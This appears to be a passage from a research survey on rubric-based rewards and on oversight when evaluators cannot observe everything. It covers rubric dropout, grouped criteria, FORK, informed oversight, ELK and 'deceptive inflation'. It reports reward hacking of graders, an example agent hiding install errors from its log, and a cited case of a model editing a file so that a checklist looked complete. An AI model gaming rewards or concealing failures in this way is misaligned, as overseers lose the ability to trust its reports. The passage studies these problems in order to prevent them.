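Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tested the method again on medical questions from RubricHub, a large collection of rubrics written by language models. GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the answers of the model trained on the new criteria to the original model's 10.6% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the model trained on the standard rubric. The new criteria helped, but training still made the answers worse by this measure.

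### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the rubric's text unchanged but removes a random share of its criteria from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

Suppose one answer beats its group's average by 1 point on a single criterion, and another beats it by 0.1 points on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being removed, both advantages average 0.5 points. But the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first answer and 0.16 for the second, so a trick that satisfies one criterion gets a less reliable reward than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

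GPT-4o-mini provided the rewards used to train the models. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, also graded the models' answers to a separate set of questions. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained without dropout on medical questions, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave rose to 72%.

| Claude's score | Medical, no dropout | Medical, about half dropped | Science, no dropout | Science, about half dropped |
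|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoint | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Average of steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Dropout limits exploitation of the listed criteria but adds no features. With dropout, the science score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 points without it. Stopping at the peak would have given better models than training to the end with dropout, but finding the peak requires a judge that the policy has not learned to exploit.

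Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria require the same thing, dropping each with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group together improved Claude's scores further in both subjects and at every model size.

Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished the current answers left Claude with an average score of 27.0% on medical questions, lower than with no intervention. Yang and colleagues suspect that this weighting concentrates training on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

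### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) addresses the problem in the bicarbonate example, where easy criteria make up for a missed critical one. A language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a professional protocol. In medical triage, the stages are ruling out emergencies, investigating, and deciding what the patient should do next. A group earns its full weight if the answer meets every criterion in it, and nothing otherwise.

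Splitting the bicarbonate rubric's criteria into two groups, the first two and the other five, lowers answer A's reward from 0.81 to 0.62. Answer B's reward stays at 0.38 because one group can still compensate for the other.

Each group also has a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's reward. The researchers tested the incentives before any training by editing 300 medical answers:

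| Edit | Change under the weighted sum | Change under the grouped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −2.2 |

The new reward is clearly better on needless tests. But deleting the key recommendation still lowers the reward by no more than naming one item raises it, so the original problem remains in a milder form.

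The next table shows the results of training Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Coverage is its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria. Appropriateness is its score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
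| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the weighted sum causes part of the loss. Limiting the length of answers raised appropriateness by only about one point. Mahmoud and colleagues favour the explanation that rubrics omit important failures, which could explain much of the remaining loss.

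The failure clauses add a few features that the criteria lacked, but the 2.3-point gain from them is within the variation between training runs, so the method mainly limits exploitation. On research questions, where breadth is part of the goal, the grouped reward did slightly worse than the weighted sum.

A model trained to imitate the answers released with the dataset scored 66.3 for appropriateness, and its HealthBench coverage was about the same as that of the model trained with the grouped reward. At least for this task, models learned something from good examples that they did not learn from the rubric rewards. However, the larger imitation-trained model lost 12 points on GPQA-Diamond.

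### Penalising what the rubric did not ask for

A standard rubric measures recall, the share of the wanted content that an answer includes. Ryu and colleagues add precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. Their reward, FORK, works as follows:

1. Split the answer into sentences and discard greetings, headings and transitions.
2. Give each criterion one unit of credit and divide it equally among the sentences that help to meet it.
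3. Count a sentence as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold chosen by a language-model grader.
4. Have the grader decide separately whether each sentence is factually correct.
5. Combine precision P and recall R into (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R).

With β equal to 1, an answer with a recall of 0.6 and three good sentences out of ten has a precision of 0.3 and a reward of 0.4. Cutting five of the useless sentences raises both precision and the reward to 0.6.

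The same study compared FORK with several simpler repairs on RubricHub's medical questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Standard rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
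| Criteria added during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| More weight on things to avoid | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Overall preference of the training grader | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The row on things to avoid gives the results of an experiment that Mahmoud and colleagues did not run. Rebalancing the weights barely helped here, and on HealthBench the win rate fell slightly, from 7.1% to 6.3%. The two general criteria covered necessity and factual correctness, which FORK also measures, but they had little effect as two more items in a long sum. Listing a feature is evidently not enough if the formula lets the policy outweigh it.

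FORK adds one feature, the correctness of every statement, to any rubric that lacks it. But its necessity test depends entirely on the existing criteria. If the rubric's author forgot to ask for a warning about a drug interaction, a sentence giving that warning earns no credit and lowers precision. Under a standard rubric, the sentence would not have affected the score. FORK is therefore a good way to limit padding, but it makes it more harmful for a rubric to leave out wanted content.

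### How the designs compare

Viswanathan and colleagues made the best direct comparison between written criteria and trained reward models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on preference pairs chosen either by a reward model (the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model or ArmoRM) or by checklists.

| Source of the preferences | FollowBench, all constraints met | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
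| None (original model) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Checklists | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

FollowBench and InFoBench test detailed instructions, while the other two benchmarks use more general requests. Only the checklists improved every score, but Skywork did better on both general tests, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. So the title *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* is too broad. Checklists work better when the user states the requirements, because a language model can then copy most of the relevant features from the prompt.

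The comparison is uneven because the checklist judge has 72 billion parameters and ArmoRM has 8 billion. Size alone does not explain the FollowBench result, though, because the same judge without a checklist produced a score of 70.3, below the original model's. On RewardBench, the checklists chose the safer answer 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork and 90.5% for ArmoRM. No study here trains all four designs on the same people's judgements and then has those people compare the resulting policies.

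The main argument for end-to-end learning is that nobody can list everything that matters. The rubric experiments support this, since most of the repairs address failures that the criteria did not prevent. When people compare two answers, they react to features they could not have named beforehand. A network can learn from those reactions, but it can also learn preferences for irrelevant features, such as triple spaces, in the same way.

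The main argument for explicit features is that people can inspect and correct them. In early experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues noticed that their policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. They added one criterion to every checklist, requiring a direct response without off-topic material. Correcting an end-to-end model would have required new training data. Separate criteria also help people see which features have been damaged. Yang and colleagues could tell that dropout mostly preserved clinical substance and analysis but did less to preserve communication.

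Explicit features may also protect preferences that rarely decide a comparison. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* that a single choice mostly reflects whichever feature mattered most. When a policy repeatedly trains on comparisons between its own answers, dominant features can crowd out the others. Their method has GPT-4o infer the features behind 10,000 comparisons from a list of 25, then gives the policy instructions meant to keep those features in their original proportions. It improved the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 2.11 points more than a similar method that relied on an external reward model. The features are still GPT-4o's guesses about why one answer won, and it can choose only from the 25 on the list.

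The results so far favour using written criteria to inform an overall judgement rather than adding up a separate verdict on each one. A single rating based on the whole rubric beat the weighted sum in *Rubrics as Rewards* and matched the grouped reward in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. An overall preference also came close to FORK's win rate, although it covered less of the rubric. One reason may be that graders make overall judgements more reliably. When Ryu and colleagues checked their training grader against three stronger models on 40 answers, the correlation was 0.85 for overall preference, 0.72 for whether an answer met a criterion, and 0.53 for whether a sentence was necessary.

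An overall rating hides the weight of each criterion, but a developer can still estimate those weights with counterfactual tests.

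## What if the evaluator cannot observe a feature that matters?

A counterfactual test checks whether changing one feature changes the evaluator's judgement, so it fails when the evaluator cannot tell that the feature has changed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an example from OpenAI's 2017 work on preference learning. People judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed to be holding it from the camera's angle, and people gave it positive feedback.

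Suppose a tester shows people two clips that differ only in whether a hand touches a ball. If the gap between the hand and the ball lies along the camera's line of sight, the clips look almost the same, and people pick each one about half the time. But if the tester tells them which clip shows contact, they will almost certainly pick that one. It would therefore be a mistake to read the even split in the usual way, as evidence that people don't care about contact and that a reward model giving it any weight has a spurious feature.

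Evaluators can therefore respond to a different feature from the one they would endorse with full information. People responded to the appearance of a grasp, but they would have wanted the reward to depend on contact if they had known the facts. A reward model that predicts their feedback perfectly will reward the appearance of a grasp even when there is no contact.

A tester can measure informed endorsement by stating the feature's value next to each clip, but only for features the tester already knows about and can measure. Mentioning a feature, such as contact, also draws attention to it, so people may give it more weight. Showing people the information also does not inform them if it is a log of several thousand lines.

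This problem is the reverse of hidden context, where the reward model lacks an input that affected people's choices. Here the simulator could give the reward model the exact distance between the hand and the ball, but training on people's judgements would still give that distance no weight beyond its effect on how the hand looks.

An evaluator who sees everything can still be unable to judge a feature that matters. Lang and Forré mention an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture, which a person may read in full without being able to tell whether it is correct. More observation would not help here, although a second camera would solve the problem with the robot hand.

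### Informed oversight

In 2016, Paul Christiano described a version of the problem that remains even if the evaluator is more capable than the AI system. For example, a system asked for an original picture might copy an existing one with a few changes. To detect this, the evaluator has to consider every picture the system might have copied, while the system needs only one. Informed oversight is the problem of giving the evaluator enough information to judge such actions.

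To see how much information is enough, suppose the system chooses the action y with the highest expected rating. If the evaluator has all the system's information and rates each action at its expected value, then

E[rating of y | system's information] = E[true value of y | system's information]

The action with the highest expected rating is then also the best one, given the system's information. The evaluator can still make mistakes, but the system cannot predict and exploit them.

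The equation can fail if the system can detect that a picture is a copy but the evaluator can't. Suppose an original picture is worth 10 points and a copy is worth nothing. An evaluator who can't tell them apart, and who thinks 90% of the pictures are original, will rate each one 9. If copying makes a picture slightly prettier, the evaluator will rate copies slightly higher, and training will favour copying.

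The evaluator could give low ratings to anything they do not fully understand, but this would also discourage useful actions that work for reasons nobody can explain. The rule is hard to apply anyway, because the evaluator understands some but not all of the consequences of almost every action.

Another option is to show the evaluator how the system produced the picture. If the system looked at a particular painting while drawing, a record of what it looked at may expose the copying. Copying is much harder to detect if the system memorised the painting during training. As Arbital's *Informed oversight* points out, the evaluator then has to understand something about the system's internal workings.

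Developers could also train the system to explain its actions. According to a comment on the Arbital page, this is easy for a sudoku, where the system can justify its answer, but in other cases a short proof can show only that something is bad. Originality is one such case, because a single earlier picture can prove copying but no short argument can prove that a picture is original. A system rewarded for good ratings therefore loses reward by giving the most useful explanation.

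In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders proposes a way to remove this conflict. The evaluator rates each action using all earlier explanations but before reading the current one, then adds a bonus only if the current one contains something new. Suppose the bonus is 3 points. If the rating took the current explanation into account, a system that admitted copying would get 0 + 3 = 3 points, while one that stayed silent would get 9. Under Saunders's rule, a system that admits copying gets 9 + 3 = 12 points the first time. After that, the evaluator recognises this kind of copying and gives it 0 points.

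The proposal works only if an explanation teaches the evaluator to recognise a whole class of copies. Saunders also acknowledges that training becomes harder when each kind of explanation earns a high reward only once. And the system may learn to deceive the evaluator in a particular way before it learns to explain what it is doing.

*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* instead accepts that the evaluator will rarely catch a copy. It requires only some chance of detection and makes the penalty inversely proportional to that chance. If a copy gets a rating of 9 and the evaluator detects one copy in 1,000, a penalty above 9,000 points makes the expected reward for copying negative.

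Such large penalties require an extremely reliable detector. If it also wrongly flagged one original picture in 1,000, drawing original pictures would be as unrewarding as copying. The system may also learn too little from such a rare penalty. If it copied 500 times, there would be a 61% chance that it was never penalized.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a system that predicts what cameras will record and searches for plans whose results look good. Some plans involve tampering with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The prediction model may contain the information that tampering will occur, and the problem is to extract it.

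The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests the narrower question of whether a model makes a prediction for the usual reason. It starts with many situations in which a diamond appears on camera because it is still in the vault. When the diamond appears in a new situation, the developer checks whether the model predicts this for the same reason. For the robot hand, the normal reason for an apparent grasp would be contact. This approach could detect a trick nobody had thought of, but it might also flag an unusual grip that works. It also requires finding the reason for a prediction inside a network, which is difficult for the same reasons as finding a reward model's features.

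### When honest feedback rewards concealment

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what ordinary RLHF does when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. They assume that the evaluator considers which events could have produced the observations and judges the average value of those events:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

Here s is the actual sequence of events, G gives the true value of a sequence, and O(s) is what the evaluator sees. The sum runs over every possible sequence s′, and B is the probability the evaluator gives to each. The evaluator chooses between behaviours by the Bradley-Terry formula, using G_obs in place of the true values. If the same events always produce the same observations, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns G_obs, up to a constant.

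In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The evaluator sees only a log, and the agent can keep error messages out of it. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and installing CUDA earns another 10. Attempts to install CUDA succeed half the time. A failed attempt loses 5 points, or 6 if the agent hides the failure.

If a log mentions only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there, which is worth 1 point, or it may have hidden a failure, which is worth −5. If the evaluator assigns these equal probability, the log's expected score is −2.

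| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True value | Value as it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries to install CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

The evaluator is honest and dislikes concealment, but their feedback still rewards it. A log that shows a failure is certainly bad and gets −4, while a log that shows none gets −2. To stop rewarding concealment, the evaluator would have to be more than 83% sure that a failure was concealed when the log shows none.

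Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They define the overestimation error of a sequence as the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it does not. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its apparent value are both higher than those of the best policy by true value. In the example, a hidden failure occurs half the time and the evaluator overestimates it by 3 points, so the policy's average error is 1.5, compared with zero for the honest policy. Its apparent value is 4.5, compared with 3.5.

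An agent can also lose true value by reducing the evaluator's underestimation error, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification. For example, an agent may print a long log that the evaluator does not want, because the evaluator would otherwise suspect that the agent had done nothing. In episode 33 of Filan's podcast AXRP, co-author Scott Emmons illustrates both failures with a child told to clean the house. Sweeping dirt under the furniture is deceptive inflation. Overjustification is taking a longer route with the broom so that his parents, who are trying to watch television, can see him working.

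Whenever the policy that looks best is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look equally good, at least one of these failures must occur. Lang and colleagues prove this for observations that involve no chance. The reason is that

apparent value = true value + average overestimation − average underestimation

If one policy looks better than another but is truly worse, the evaluator must overestimate it more or underestimate it less.

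Emmons says the definition of "deceptive" deliberately makes no claim about the agent's reasoning, although the word may suggest an intention to mislead. An agent that learned by trial and error to suppress errors would count as deceptive. Filan points out that the definition depends on the comparison policy. The best policy might keep the evaluator exceptionally well informed, and then an agent that merely explained less could count as deceptive. Filan also suggests that overjustification may have benefits, since the extra information could help people design the next system.

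An agent would gain nothing by hiding errors if the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge. An evaluator who knew that the agent always tried to install CUDA and hid any error would treat a log with only the drivers as a failure worth −5. The evaluator would then value hiding errors at 3.0, its true value, which is below the 3.5 for honest logging. Lang and colleagues consider such complete knowledge unrealistic, but the example suggests that telling evaluators about an agent's known habits would help.

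The installation example is deliberately simple, but Lang and Forré cite similar behaviour in language models. In a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, a model edited a file without the simulated evaluator's knowledge, so that a checklist appeared complete. The same year, Wen and colleagues found that models could mislead people with limited time or expertise about how well the models had answered questions or written programs.

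### Correcting for mistaken beliefs

A developer who knows what the evaluator believed can use those beliefs to interpret the feedback. If people approved of the robot hand because they thought it had grasped the ball, their approval is evidence that they value grasping. Lang and colleagues tested this idea with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF learned a suboptimal policy in four settings, and accounting for the evaluator's beliefs led to the optimal policy in three of them.

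The remaining failure came from the CUDA example with the numbers above. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the comparisons determine only an average of the two rewards. A reward model could give a large bonus for succeeding with errors suppressed and still fit all the feedback. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted some remaining ambiguity there too.

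It is unrealistic to expect people to assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs as feature strengths:

true value of a behaviour = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₖλₖ

evaluator's rating = w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + wₖεₖ

Here λ is the true strength of a feature, ε is the strength the evaluator believes it has, and w is its weight. The weights are the same in both formulas, so a mistaken rating can still reveal what the evaluator values.

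One of the paper's examples involves code with four features. The table shows what the evaluator believes about each piece of code. The ratings use invented weights of −10 for a vulnerability, −3 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 4 for validity.

| Code | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −6 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
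| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Code E contains a vulnerability that the evaluator missed. If the developer has ratings only for B to E, any weight on vulnerabilities fits them, even a positive one. Adding A's rating determines the weight, because the evaluator believes that A has a vulnerability and is otherwise the same as E. Subtracting E's rating from A's gives a weight of −10. The evaluator rated E 4, so its true value is 4 − 10 = −6.

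A learner that assumed the evaluator had noticed both vulnerabilities would treat A and E as identical code with ratings of −6 and 4. The best fit would give vulnerabilities a weight of −5. If the evaluator had missed nine out of ten vulnerabilities, the weight would be only −1. A policy could then gain reward by adding a vulnerability that made the code two units simpler.

The evaluator therefore does not have to notice every vulnerability, but recovering the true values in this way requires a lot of other knowledge. The developer must know:

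- which features the evaluator cares about
- how strongly the evaluator believed each feature was present in each rated example
- how strongly each feature is really present in any behaviour the policy might produce

The evaluator's beliefs must also vary enough. Lang and Forré prove that the ratings determine the true values if the true feature strengths of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the lists of believed strengths. Without prior knowledge about the feature weights, this condition is also necessary. It fails if some behaviour has a feature that the evaluator never believes is present. The ratings can sometimes still determine the true values if the developer has prior knowledge, for example that one feature weight is the negative of another.

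A developer who knew where every vulnerability was could tell the evaluator about them. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify an evaluator's beliefs exactly, and show that a broader model can replace an exact model of those beliefs. A single linear map must be able to convert the broader model's features into the evaluator's, for both the true and the believed strengths. The evaluator's beliefs, as represented in the broader model, must also vary enough to remove all ambiguity.

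They propose building such a model from the internal representations of large pretrained networks, partly because sparse autoencoders can translate these linearly into features that people understand. The proposal is speculative, and evidence that sparse autoencoders miss or merge features makes it less convincing. The model would also have to represent the evaluator's mistakes, not just the truth. But an approximate model may still be useful. In their earlier framework, Lang and colleagues proved that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided that exact beliefs would leave no ambiguity.

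### Helping the evaluator see more

Giving the evaluator better information avoids much of this modelling. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap judgements based on partial observations with a few expensive ones based on full observations. For code, a security specialist could inspect a small sample, and comparing the specialist's ratings with the usual ones would show how much the usual evaluators were missing. The sample would have to include enough unsafe code, since a rare vulnerability might otherwise not appear in it.

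Lang and colleagues also suggest letting the evaluator question the system about whatever affects the reward. This would work well if the answers were reliable, but training the system to earn good ratings also gives it an incentive to give answers that raise those ratings. In 2024, Lang and colleagues described extracting a system's knowledge for this purpose as an unsolved problem.

Another AI model might help check the answers. Wang and colleagues found that Claude usually rejected the invented details that a reward model favoured, but they did not test whether Claude could help people notice those details.

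The reward model needs the extra information too. If evaluators watch the robot hand from two cameras but the reward model receives images from only one, whether the hand is touching the object becomes hidden context. The reward model must give the same score to a real grasp and a false one that look identical from that camera, however accurate the evaluators' judgements are.
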